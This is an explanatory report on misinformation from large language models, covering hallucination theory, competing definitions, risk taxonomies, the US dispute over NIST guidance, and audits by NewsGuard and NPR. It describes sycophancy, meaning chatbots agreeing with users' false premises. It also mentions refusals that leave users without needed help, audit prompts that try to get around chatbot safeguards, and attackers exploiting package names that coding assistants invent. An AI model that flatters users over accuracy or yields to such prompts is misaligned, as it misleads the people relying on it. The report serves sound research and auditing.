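# Misinformation as a risk of large language models: polarisation, public health, bias and trust

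## The argument that language models cause harm through misinformation

A large language model (LLM) is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations, and then train further to answer requests. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Researchers who survey the risks of LLMs often treat misinformation as a separate category. They argue that the models produce false statements, that people believe them, and that these beliefs polarise people, damage public health, reinforce discrimination and lower trust in the models and in other sources.

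Some of the argument that language models cause harm through misinformation is well documented and some is conjecture, but survey papers tend to present both in the same tone. An example makes them easier to tell apart. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism, and the chatbot wrongly answers that studies have proved a link. The claim goes back to a 1990s study that its journal later retracted. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, polled 2,480 American adults in May 2026 and found that 66% had heard it.

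The chatbot's answer is *misinformation*, meaning content that is false or misleading by the best available evidence, whatever the intent. It would also be *disinformation* if somebody had produced or spread it to deceive, for instance by setting up the chatbot to put parents off vaccination. A *hallucination* is a fluent statement by a model that neither its input nor reliable evidence supports, such as a citation of a journal article that does not exist. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or balance. A parent who opens by insisting that the vaccine caused a son's autism makes a sycophantic answer more likely.

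### How a model comes to state falsehoods

An LLM writes text one token at a time, where a token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) describes two stages of training that shape these probabilities. In pretraining, developers adjust the model until its predictions fit a huge body of existing text. In fine-tuning, they train it to be helpful and follow instructions, typically using human feedback on its answers. Neither stage gives the model a built-in way to check whether a sentence is true, and its invented answers are as fluent as its true ones.

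Training text is an obvious possible source of misinformation. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger et al., 2021) points out that web text contains many statements not meant as fact, such as those in novels and jokes, as well as honest mistakes and deliberate deception. A model that fits such text faithfully will give some probability to all of it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) calls this problem "garbage in, garbage out", but adds that fine-tuning reduces such errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism is among the most common misconceptions, so developers have had ample opportunity to train models not to repeat it.

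Clean data would not cure the problem. Weidinger and colleagues imagined a model that has seen only the true sentences "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat". It may well give a fair probability to "Leila owns a cat", which fits the pattern and is false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turned this sort of observation into a theorem. Suppose the training text contains no errors at all. Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and write err for the probability that the model generates something from E. Now use the same model as a classifier. Show it a mixture, half valid texts and half random errors, and count a text as valid whenever the model's probability for it exceeds 1/|E|. Call the share of wrong verdicts err_iiv (for "is it valid"). Then

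err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the sizes of the two sets and δ is a measure of miscalibration, which one can expect to be small after pretraining. Roughly, a model whose probabilities do not separate valid text from invalid text must also generate invalid text, at about twice the rate at which it misclassifies.

Birthdays illustrate the theorem. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, which keeps |V|/|E| small, and nothing in a name predicts the date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. Many texts deny a link between MMR and autism, so the theorem gives little reason to expect an error on the parent's basic question. It gives more reason to expect errors on details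 that few pages record, such as the title of a study or the rules for a catch-up dose in a small country.

The bound applies to models straight after pretraining. Fine-tuning could in principle remove these errors by teaching a model to answer "I don't know", so OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the research, rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues blame their persistence on scoring. Most tests of LLMs give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong or missing one. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average and an abstention earns none, so guessing always raises the expected score. If a wrong answer instead had t/(1 − t) points deducted, a guess would earn p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, the deduction is three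 points, and guessing raises the expected score only above 75% confidence. Two of OpenAI's older models illustrate the current incentive. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

True statements can also become false over time, such as "Obama is president", which was correct in 2015. A model has no training text from after a date called its knowledge cutoff, but it may still give plausible answers about later events. Outbreak counts and vaccination schedules become outdated in this way. Fine-tuning creates a separate problem, because training that rewards answers that seem helpful also rewards agreement. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) treats sycophancy as an extreme case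 of misplaced confidence, in which a model accepts a user's false premise even though it could have answered correctly.

Many chatbots can now search the web, which helps with facts that are rare or have changed. The software adds the pages it finds to the model's input, and the model draws on them to answer. Sharpton and colleagues argue that this changes where errors come from but doesn't remove them, because a model can still misread an accurate page or repeat an inaccurate one. *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (Simon Fraser University, 2026) reports that researchers asked six chatbots common questions about autism, Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy, and the chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers.

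Official pages are not always accurate either. The website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used to say that studies showed no connection between vaccines and autism. In November 2025, Axios (2025) reported, the agency changed this to say that studies have not ruled out a connection. A spokesman for the health department defended the change as "gold standard, evidence-based science", but KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty* (2025) calls the new assertion false. A chatbot that retrieved the page and summarised it accurately would pass on a misleading claim without hallucinating anything. This could happen with America.gov, a chatbot launched by the White House in September 2026 that promises answers only from official government sources, including the CDC. The physician and journalist Céline Gounder asked it 37 health questions and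 reports a mixture of right and wrong answers in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (2026).

### How the argument took shape

Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, wrote when GPT-3 was the best-known language model and few people outside the field had used one. They made misinformation one of six areas of risk and listed three harms under it: false beliefs, material damage from falsehoods about subjects such as medicine or law, and advice that leads users to act unethically or illegally. They covered deliberate deception separately, under malicious use. In a single sentence on polarisation in the misinformation chapter, they suggested that a false answer can increase it by making a person more confident of an unfounded opinion they already held. They feared that widespread misinformation would increase distrust and erode the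 shared knowledge on which democratic decisions depend.

They labelled the spread of false information an "observed risk", but their two examples showed only what models had produced, not a reader who came to believe something false. GPT-3 tended to answer factual questions with common names like "America" when the right answer was an obscure town in Namibia. When medical practitioners tested a chatbot built on GPT-3, it told a fictitious patient that they should kill themselves. The authors conceded that the risk was "not entirely new" and argued that LLMs might increase its scale.

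One of their arguments has aged well, with a qualification. They wrote that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to rely on it. For the more accurate model to cause more false beliefs, people would have to rely on it far more than on the other. It gives one false answer per hundred questions, while the less accurate model gives fifty. If people asked both models equally many questions and believed every answer from the more accurate one, it would cause more false beliefs only if they believed the other less than 2% of the time. The argument is stronger if people who rely heavily on a model also ask it many more questions, or questions with more at stake, and both seem likely enough.

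Later classifications of AI risk kept misinformation as a category and widened it. Weidinger and colleagues' *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) included realistic false images, and warned that synthetic falsehoods could erode public trust in evidence and contaminate shared resources such as Wikipedia. Chua, Li and colleagues' *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024), a survey by computer scientists in Australia, covered nearly the whole argument in one paragraph. It took its definition of misinformation from a 2022 version of the Weidinger taxonomy, and much of its account of the causes also appears there. Its own examples were of GPT-4 giving an irrelevant link for a reference and naming GPT-3 as the latest version of GPT.

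The argument is that users may believe a convincing answer they cannot check. Such beliefs may erode trust in AI systems, experts and public figures, which leads to social and political polarisation. False information about vaccines during Covid-19 is one example. Biased output may also reinforce stereotypes and discrimination. People who act on false answers make bad decisions, like a farmer who decides when to plant using outdated weather information.

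The proposed mechanism for polarisation changed between 2021 and 2024. Weidinger and colleagues attributed it to hardened opinions, whereas Chua and colleagues attribute it to lost trust, and evidence for one would not be evidence for the other. The argument about stereotypes does not depend on falsehood, since a text can demean a group through selection and emphasis even when every sentence in it is true. The studies that Chua and colleagues cite for polarisation date from 2017 to 2022, too early to cover the mass use of chatbots that began with ChatGPT at the end of 2022. The models that both papers describe are now long out of date.

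### The four premises

Set out in order, the argument needs four things to be true.

1. Models produce false or misleading content at a rate that matters.
2. People see it and believe it.
3. The result is polarisation, damage to health, discrimination or lost trust.
4. This harm exceeds what would have happened without the models.

All four have to hold for the same harm. One crude way to combine them is to multiply the number of answers people read by the share that are false, the share of those that people believe, and the average harm per false belief, and then subtract the harm the same people would have suffered from whatever they would have consulted instead. The result is negative if those other sources would have done more harm.

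A parent who asks the question bluntly may not get a false answer. Vaccines Today's *Vaccine information* quotes an answer from GPT-4, a 2023 model, that there was "no credible scientific evidence" of a link, although the same article puts inaccurate answers from LLMs at around 10–15%. Models may have more trouble with newer claims. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake content and false claims then circulating online, and received misinformation both before and after it published its own articles on them.

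The parent then has to believe the answer. KFF found that a fifth of US adults use AI tools for health advice at least weekly, and that 35% of these users thought it definitely or probably true that MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism, compared with 20% of adults who never use AI for health advice. The relationship remained after controlling for age, race and ethnicity, education and partisanship. It would appear if chatbots led people to believe the claim, but also if people who already doubt vaccines turned to chatbots more often, and a poll taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The gap for social media was wider, at 37% against 16%.

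Even if the parent believes the claim, it damages health only if the parent acts on it, for example by refusing the vaccine, and an infection follows. Among parents who had skipped or delayed recommended vaccines, 57% accepted the MMR claim, compared with 30% of other parents. This is consistent with the belief driving the decision, though some parents may adopt the belief afterwards to justify what they did. Polarisation would require many such parents to move away from everyone else, in their views or in their feelings about the other side. Trust could shift in either direction. A parent who believes the chatbot may stop trusting the paediatrician, while one who discovers the error may stop trusting the chatbot, which is arguably sensible. The example has little to do with discrimination unless false answers mostly affect particular groups, such as speakers of languages in which the model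 performs poorly.

The remaining comparison is with a world without chatbots, and the MMR claim is a difficult case for the argument. The claim is older than any LLM. In KFF's question-by-question results (2026), 65% of US adults had heard it in 2023, 63% in 2025 and 66% in 2026, and belief in it did not change notably either. KFF's *Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026) found that monthly use of AI for health information had risen from 17% to 29% of adults in two years. If chatbots were spreading this myth on a large scale, one would expect awareness or belief to have risen by now. The figures are too coarse to exclude a small effect, or a larger one that accurate answers from the same chatbots have cancelled out. The comparison also depends on what the parent would otherwise have consulted. Vaccines Today reports research from 2025 and earlier suggesting that LLMs may be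 more accurate than search engines on vaccines. If so, a parent who switches from a search engine to an LLM could end up better informed even if some of its answers are false.

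## What counts as misinformation, and what does not

Researchers who compare chatbots with search engines have to count misinformation, and they do not all count the same things. In *False memories to fake news*, Ruiz Iglesias, Benett and colleagues (2026) traced how academic papers have used the word. In the 1950s it was uncommon and appeared mostly in medicine and public health, in titles such as "Combating Food Misinformation and Quackery". Psychologists later adopted it for experiments in which a suggestion, sometimes only the wording of a question, changed what people remembered of an event. Since about 2016 it has mainly meant false statements that people share on social media. The database they used has 118 papers from 2011 with the word in their title, abstract or other metadata, and 3,380 from 2023.

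Memory researchers study what a person believes after hearing something, while social media researchers more often study how false content circulates. They will sometimes disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is misinformation, because a false statement can fail to convince anyone and a true one can leave a false impression.

Current definitions differ on whether misinformation has to be false or can also be content that misleads. Two narrow definitions require something in the content to be wrong. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) defines misinformation as content that contradicts the best available evidence, and *Large Language Models as Information Sources* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines it as false or partially false information. Two broader definitions also include misleading content. One is in *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, an entry in the Open Worldwide Application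 Security Project's (OWASP) list of ten risks for LLM applications. The other is in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, a database of more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. None of the four definitions requires an intention to deceive.

### Six hard cases

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot about the MMR vaccine and it repeats a headline, "Toddler diagnosed with autism weeks after MMR jab". The headline may well be true. Children usually get their first dose at about the age when signs of autism become noticeable, so some diagnoses will follow a vaccination by chance. A narrow definition of misinformation, which covers only false statements, excludes the headline, but a broader one includes it because many readers will infer that the vaccine caused the autism. Under the broader definition, researchers can't just check each sentence against the evidence. They also have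 to ask readers what they concluded, or have coders guess, and coders will probably agree less about an implication than about a date.

A one-sided answer raises the same problem on a larger scale. The chatbot could accurately describe the fevers and rare seizures that can follow the vaccine and never mention what measles does to children. Only a broad definition of misinformation can include this. Zhou and colleagues don't count it as misinformation but treat the omission of critical details as a separate fault, which in public health can do just as much harm. Their example comes from experts on intimate partner violence, who said that a safety plan is always a priority and that an answer without one is harmful. To measure omissions, researchers need a list of what an adequate answer contains, and the result depends heavily on that list, since every answer leaves something out. Experts may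 agree on a list for a safety question, but choosing one for a question such as whether to raise the minimum wage comes close to taking a side.

A refusal asserts nothing, so no definition of misinformation includes it, but refusals still affect measured error rates. If a chatbot gets 100 questions, answers 50 correctly and 10 falsely, and refuses the other 40, its error rate is 10% of all questions and about 17% of those it answered. A developer could lower the first figure by making the model refuse more often, and a parent who gets no answer may turn to a worse source. Auditors therefore need to report refusals separately, though they differ in how they code them. The reason given for a refusal can also be false, as when a chatbot declines to answer the MMR question because "scientists are still debating it". In a similar example from OWASP, chatbots suggested uncertainty about health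 treatments where there was none, and users came to believe that unsupported treatments were still under debate.

Suppose the chatbot's first paragraph states that studies have proved a link between MMR and autism, and its fourth mentions that a journal retracted the best-known of these studies. Zhou and colleagues' definition covers this answer with the phrase "partially false", and they also have a separate type for contradictory or confusing statements. Under the other definitions, a coder who judges each sentence would count the first paragraph as misinformation, while one who judges the whole answer might not. The better unit of analysis depends on how far people read and what they remember, and researchers can test both. A general notice such as "AI may make mistakes" helps readers less than a specific caveat, because it doesn't identify the wrong statement. Shao notes that the effect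 of such notices on public trust is unknown.

A claim that was true last year but no longer is counts as misinformation under both narrow and broad definitions if a chatbot presents it as current. It makes sense to judge a chatbot's claims against the "best available evidence" on the day it answers, since the model writes new text each time. A model can date a claim by adding "as of 2025", much as an old newspaper article carries its date. This makes the outdated statement true again, though perhaps not useful. Auditors also have to keep their answer keys up to date, or they will mark correct new answers as errors.

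Questions on which experts disagree are the hardest to classify. Shao points out that AI tools often answer questions about unsettled science, where no credible ground truth exists. Neither side's answer then contradicts the best available evidence, so a narrow definition of misinformation excludes both. A broad definition would include an answer that presents one side as settled. Auditors can leave such questions out, which makes their results easier to defend but uninformative about the subjects on which a model may have most influence, or they can grade whether the answer reports the disagreement. Both approaches require someone to decide which questions are open. An auditor who relied on the CDC's revised page on vaccines and autism would have to treat the question of whether the MMR vaccine causes autism as open, while one who sided with KFF against that page would not.

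### Hallucination and human error

Some researchers think that the origin of a falsehood should also matter. People spread misinformation because they are mistaken, want something to be true or want to deceive. Shao argues that a model has no such beliefs or intentions, and that its errors come from flaws in the training data, an opaque training process and weak checks on the output. Shao arranges inaccuracies in a ring by how much control people have over them. People have the most control over deliberate deception and badly written prompts, less over safeguards that accidentally produce falsehoods, and very little over hallucinations, since a user starts the process but does not choose the error.

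Shao's opening example fits this scheme poorly. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, a summary that appears with search results, presented an April Fools' joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. People wrote the joke and the system repeated it, so this was a retrieval error, not a hallucination in the usual sense. Shao defines hallucination more broadly, to cover any plausible output that contains fabricated or inaccurate information.

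The article is also inconsistent about whether hallucinations are misinformation. It first calls them "a distinct form of misinformation" but concludes that they are different from misinformation. The first view follows from Shao's own definition, which disregards the cause. The question hardly matters for measurement, because a parent who believes in a non-existent study is equally wrong whether a person or a model made it up.

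The distinction matters more for remedies. Fact-checkers usually start with a claim that is already circulating and that somebody vouches for. A hallucination may appear only once, in a private conversation, and have no author to correct. Shao suggests that people may be less likely to challenge such content. Shao also suggests that fluent, authoritative wording may make hallucinations persuasive, but calls this speculative.

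### How classifications draw the line

The most harmful fault in an answer may not be a false statement. Zhou and colleagues held six online focus groups with ten public health professionals and ten members of the public, each about vaccines, opioid use disorder or intimate partner violence. The researchers put questions adapted from social media posts to ChatGPT and Google's AI Overview, and the participants commented aloud on the answers. The researchers derived nine types of low-quality information from the transcripts and notes. Misinformation is one type, and the others are dangerous advice, oversimplified answers, omission of critical details, exaggeration, biased statements, outdated or non-representative conclusions, contradictory or confusing statements, and incorrect prioritisation.

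A fact-check would miss several of these faults. A chatbot may advise someone with an abusive partner to set clear boundaries, which sounds reasonable, but one professional warned that announcing a boundary can provoke further abuse. Participants also noticed that chatbots often answer in lists, and that readers may mistake the order for a ranking. The study is good evidence that such faults exist and that people with relevant experience consider them serious. It can't show how common they are, because the groups were small and the researchers had told participants beforehand that LLMs can be inaccurate, which probably encouraged them to look for problems. The types also overlap, since an outdated conclusion is often false.

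The MIT AI Risk Initiative had a different task, which was to sort risks of every kind. Its repository has seven domains with 24 subdomains, and misinformation is the third domain. Much of what survey papers discuss under misinformation ends up elsewhere:

| Part of the argument | Subdomain in the MIT repository |
|---|---|
| False answers, and harm to people who act on them | 3.1 False or misleading information |
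| Loss of shared facts and weaker social cohesion | 3.2 Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality |
| Unfair treatment or portrayal of a group | 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation |
| Less accurate answers for some groups | 1.3 Unequal performance across groups |
| Deliberate deception on a large scale | 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale |
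| Too much trust in a model | 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use |
| Mistrust of a model that nobody can explain | 7.4 Lack of transparency or interpretability |

Some of these boundaries depend on intent, some on who is harmed and some on the user's behaviour, so one event can belong to several categories. The false MMR answer falls under 3.1 if it is an accident and under 4.1 if it is part of a disinformation campaign. If the chatbot makes the mistake only in Somali, 1.3 also applies. If the parent has started consulting the chatbot instead of a doctor, 5.1 applies too. Anyone who counts incidents or studies only under the misinformation domain will miss some of the relevant harms.

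The description of 3.2 is also narrower than its title. It refers to highly personalised misinformation that creates "filter bubbles", in which people see only what matches their existing beliefs. A chatbot that gave everyone the same false answer would pollute the information ecosystem in any ordinary sense, but it would not fit that description, and it could make people's beliefs more alike.

OWASP treats misinformation as a vulnerability of applications. It lists security breaches, reputational damage and legal liability as consequences, but not polarisation. In one of its examples, Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a traveller about bereavement fares, and the airline lost the resulting lawsuit. In another, ChatGPT invented legal cases, which caused trouble in court. In a third, coding assistants sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. An attacker can find out which names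 the assistants tend to invent and publish malicious packages under those names, which developers then install when they follow the assistant's suggestion. The harm in this third example involves both a hallucination and an attacker's malice, so it would be awkward to classify as either accident or deception.

OWASP's approach is useful because it identifies someone who can fix the problem. The company that runs the application can have it retrieve information from verified sources, validate important outputs automatically, train staff to check them and clearly label the system's limits. The approach works less well for harms that no single customer would notice, such as a slight slant in answers to millions of people.

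### Whether the four harms belong together

Some survey papers list polarisation, damage to public health, discrimination and lost trust under misinformation, and they have some good reasons to do so. A false answer can contribute to all four, so a more accurate model might reduce them together. The harms may also reinforce one another. Someone who loses trust in doctors because of a false claim may ignore their advice later, and a group that gets worse answers about its health may suffer both discrimination and illness. An analyst who studied each harm separately could overlook these connections. A single category also makes developers who check for wrong medical facts less likely to forget the social effects.

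The case against grouping polarisation, public health harm, bias and loss of trust as misinformation is that falsehood is neither necessary nor sufficient for most of them. A true statement can harden someone's political views or demean a group, and a false answer about a birthday causes none of the four harms. Grouping also makes it easy to mistake evidence of one harm for evidence of the others. An audit that finds many false answers about vaccines provides little information about polarisation, but in a survey paper it may appear to support the whole category.

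A remedy for one problem can also worsen another. A model that refuses more often makes fewer false statements but leaves some people without help they needed. Stronger warnings may make people less likely to accept a model's output when it is wrong (*over-reliance*) but more likely to reject it when it is right (*under-reliance*). Trust fits the category least well, because lower trust in an unreliable model is a benefit.

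The case against a shared category seems stronger when the aim is to measure harm. The category is a useful reminder of what to look for, but each harm, including those from answers that contain nothing false, needs its own evidence.

### The dispute over official guidance

Whether misinformation belongs on a list of AI risks has become a political question in the United States. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, released its AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. In its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to revise the framework and "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

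The plan (unofficial copy in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) gives this instruction in a section on free speech and American values. It says that developers should build AI systems with freedom of expression in mind, that government policy should not interfere with this, and that AI bought by the government should reflect truth and not "social engineering agendas". A related executive order claims that diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) distorts facts about sex, gender and race, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America’s AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025).

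The section doesn't explain how a word in voluntary guidance restricts speech, but a link is plausible. *AI in every home*, an analysis by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found that many organisations that commented on the plan regarded the framework as a workable US standard for AI. If such a standard lists misinformation as a risk, developers have a reason to steer models away from claims that officials consider false, and officials may be mistaken or partisan. The hard cases give this worry some force, because a broad definition includes true statements that mislead and one-sided answers on open questions. A government that decided which of these to discourage would have considerable influence over what people read.

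The argument is much weaker for plain errors, because stopping a chatbot from inventing a court case or a vaccine dose seems unlikely to restrict anyone's freedom of speech. The same section of the plan also requires officials to judge what is true. The government is to contract only with LLM developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", and NIST is to evaluate Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed "DeepSeek Models Advance CCP Narratives" among its work on Chinese models. Defenders of the plan could fairly reply that a government may set conditions on what it buys and may study a rival's technology without regulating its citizens' speech, but somebody still has to decide which answers are accurate and which are slanted.

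Critics of the plan have focused on its other provisions. A week after its release, the Federation of American Scientists welcomed much of it but objected to removing DEI and climate change from the framework, which it thought would weaken US leadership on the social challenges of AI. That objection did not mention misinformation. Truthout's *Trump’s Federal Guidelines for AI May Turbocharge Climate Denial and Racist Bias* quotes Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union, who warned that the president's executive order on AI bias could "undercut efforts to eliminate bias".

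A more specific objection would be that organisations use the framework as a checklist and may stop testing for a risk it no longer names. How much this matters depends on the kind of misinformation. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) lists "valid and reliable" first among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and a company could test for invented doses under that heading without using the word misinformation. Misleading headlines and one-sided answers fit that heading less well, and they are also the cases where the free-speech argument is strongest.

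NIST had not published the revised framework by early December 2026. Its March presentation listed the revision as upcoming work, and in June *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST's main page on the subject, stated that version 1.0 "is being revised". The agency released a concept note in April, but for a separate profile on critical infrastructure. The plan's instruction names only the framework, so it leaves open what will happen to NIST's July 2024 companion profile on generative AI.

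An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. NIST modified its 2017 topic page on the subject the day after the order. The page is titled *Super intelligence* but still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

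## How often chatbots repeat false claims, and how this is measured

Researchers usually test the first premise, that models produce false or misleading content at a rate that matters, by running a *misinformation audit*. They ask several chatbots a fixed set of questions and classify each answer as repeating, correcting or avoiding a false claim. In audits of the main chatbots in 2025 and 2026, failure rates ranged from about 4% to 90%. Most of that range reflects differences in what the researchers asked and what they counted as a failure.

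Error rates can vary widely even within one study. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit research organisation, draws on 2,400 answers about US elections collected from six models in June 2026. In English, 29% of the answers to practical questions, for example about registration or voting by mail, were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. When leading questions assumed a false or misleading claim, no model affirmed such claims more than 4% of the time. Accurate reports of the study could give very different impressions of chatbots' reliability, depending on which figure they cite.

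### The parts of an audit

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, runs a monthly audit that news outlets often quote. Its analysts start from a catalogue of provably false claims, which they find by monitoring popular news sources and known publishers of falsehoods, according to NewsGuard's *False Claim Fingerprints Process*. Each month they select ten claims that are spreading. The subjects for June 2025 included the war between Israel and Iran, the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers and Moldova's upcoming elections (NewsGuard, 2025). The sample is deliberately hard for chatbots, since every claim in it is false, has already spread, and may be too recent for there to be much reliable reporting on it.

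According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, the analysts then write three prompts for each claim. In the "innocent" prompt they ask about the claim neutrally, in the "leading" prompt they assume it is true and ask for more detail, and in the "malign actor" prompt they try to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. One claim in August 2025 was that Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. In the innocent prompt, the analysts ask whether Grosu did so. In a leading prompt they might ask why, and in a malign one they might request a news report about the public's outrage.

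Each answer goes into one of three categories. A *debunk* refutes the claim or identifies it as misinformation. A *non-response* does neither, for instance when the chatbot says it lacks the context to judge. *Misinformation* repeats the claim, either as fact or with only a caveat urging caution, so an answer that reports the sheep remark and urges caution counts the same as one that reports it as fact.

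NewsGuard puts three prompts on each of ten claims to ten chatbots, which gives 30 answers per chatbot and 300 in total. In the launch edition, 90 of the 300 answers contained misinformation, 88 were non-responses and 122 were debunks, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*. NewsGuard's headline percentages are shares of all these prompts, including the ones that chatbots declined to answer. They don't directly measure how often chatbots repeat false claims when people ask ordinary questions. Desmarais, in *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?*, reported the August 2025 audit for Euronews under the words "1 in 3 AI answers are false", which is true only of answers to the audit's prompts.

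A third of the prompts ask for misinformation outright. People who write such prompts are not looking for the truth, so a compliant answer misleads only those they later share it with, if anyone. In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard calls the leading and malign prompts "a feature, not a bug", because some users want to confirm what they already believe and some propagandists use chatbots to write at scale. That is a good reason to run a stress test, but the result is not the error rate an ordinary user would encounter. NewsGuard sells similar tests and its catalogue of claims to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, though it publishes its coding rules and offers prompts to outside researchers on request.

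### Whether false answers doubled

The ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Over the same year, non-responses fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard links the two changes, saying that chatbots gained live web search, stopped declining questions about the news, and began to draw on unreliable pages. Refusals had been common in 2024. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* describes a test before that year's UK general election in which Google's Gemini often declined to answer, while ChatGPT-4o generally answered.

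In August 2024 the chatbots answered 69 of every 100 prompts and refused the rest, and 18 of their answers were false. A year later they answered all 100, and 35 answers were false. The share of all prompts that received a false answer therefore nearly doubled, but the error rate among answered prompts rose by about a third, from 26% to 35%. NewsGuard (2025) also reported a broader "fail rate", which counts refusals as failures, and this fell from 49% to 35%.

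Which figure to use depends on the purpose. The rate of false claims per prompt measures how often falsehoods reach users, and it did nearly double. The rate among answered prompts is more useful to a user deciding whether to believe an answer they have received. The fail rate suits someone who wants to know how often a chatbot will answer a question correctly.

Even the 26% may understate the error rate of the 2024 chatbots, because they were presumably declining the harder questions. Debunks rose from 51% to 65% over the year. If the claims in both months were equally hard and nothing else changed, then of the 31 prompts in every 100 that chatbots used to decline, 14 became debunks and 17 became false answers, an error rate of 55%. If the 2024 chatbots had answered everything, they might have done no better than the later ones.

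The claims were probably not equally hard, however. Results from other months show how much the figures move:

| Edition of the audit | False | Non-response | Debunk | False among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch edition | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

The third row comes from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), which covered 11 chatbots. A comparison of August 2024 with July 2025 would show false answers hardly rising as a share of all prompts and falling as a share of answered prompts. The fail rate was 40% in June 2025, 25% in July and 35% in August. The chatbots probably did not change that much from month to month, but the claims were new each time. All the chatbots face the same ten claims and may well find the same web pages, so 300 answers contain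 far less information than 300 independent ones would.

Each chatbot's score is based on 30 answers, so a single answer shifts it by more than three percentage points. In the August 2025 results, listed by the technology news site The Decoder, Claude repeated false claims in three answers (10%) and Gemini in five (about 17%), a difference that means little. Perplexity went from no false answers in August 2024 to 14 out of 30 in August 2025, which is hard to attribute to chance, although the two tests used different claims.

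### Chinese and Western chatbots

How refusals are counted matters even more in a later NewsGuard audit. Lin and Blachez (August 2026) reported in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western chatbots. They attribute the gap mainly to refusals, since the Chinese chatbots often decline to discuss subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive.

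The two fail rates are a poor measure of how often the chatbots repeated false claims, because they also count declined prompts. Suppose the Chinese chatbots declined 35 of every 100 prompts and repeated the false claim in 18, while the Western ones declined 2 and repeated it in 22. The fail rates would be 53% and 24%, as in the audit, but the Chinese chatbots would have repeated fewer false claims per prompt. Among answered prompts, they would still have repeated the claim more often, in 28% of cases against 22%.

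There is a good argument for counting these refusals as failures. A chatbot that won't discuss a subject does what a censor would want, and the user never learns that the claim is false. The 53% is therefore a reasonable measure of how poorly the Chinese chatbots correct Chinese propaganda, but it is not the rate at which they spread it.

### Chatbots compared with search engines

None of these figures shows whether people would have been better off with another source. NPR, the US public radio network, worked with NewsGuard on a test that covered search engines as well as chatbots. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* explains that NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025, along with a fact-check of each. The researchers wrote a neutral and a leading question for every narrative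 and no malign prompts. In mid-July 2026 they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, for a total of 180 answers. NPR also collected first-page results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, and the AI summaries that all but Yandex sometimes show.

NPR judged each AI answer on three criteria: whether it opened with a correct yes or no or a direct challenge to the false premise, whether it accurately analysed the premise or the sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. NPR coded an answer as a debunk if it met all three criteria, a complete failure if it met none, and muddled if it met only some. It judged the gist of each answer and did not check every sentence.

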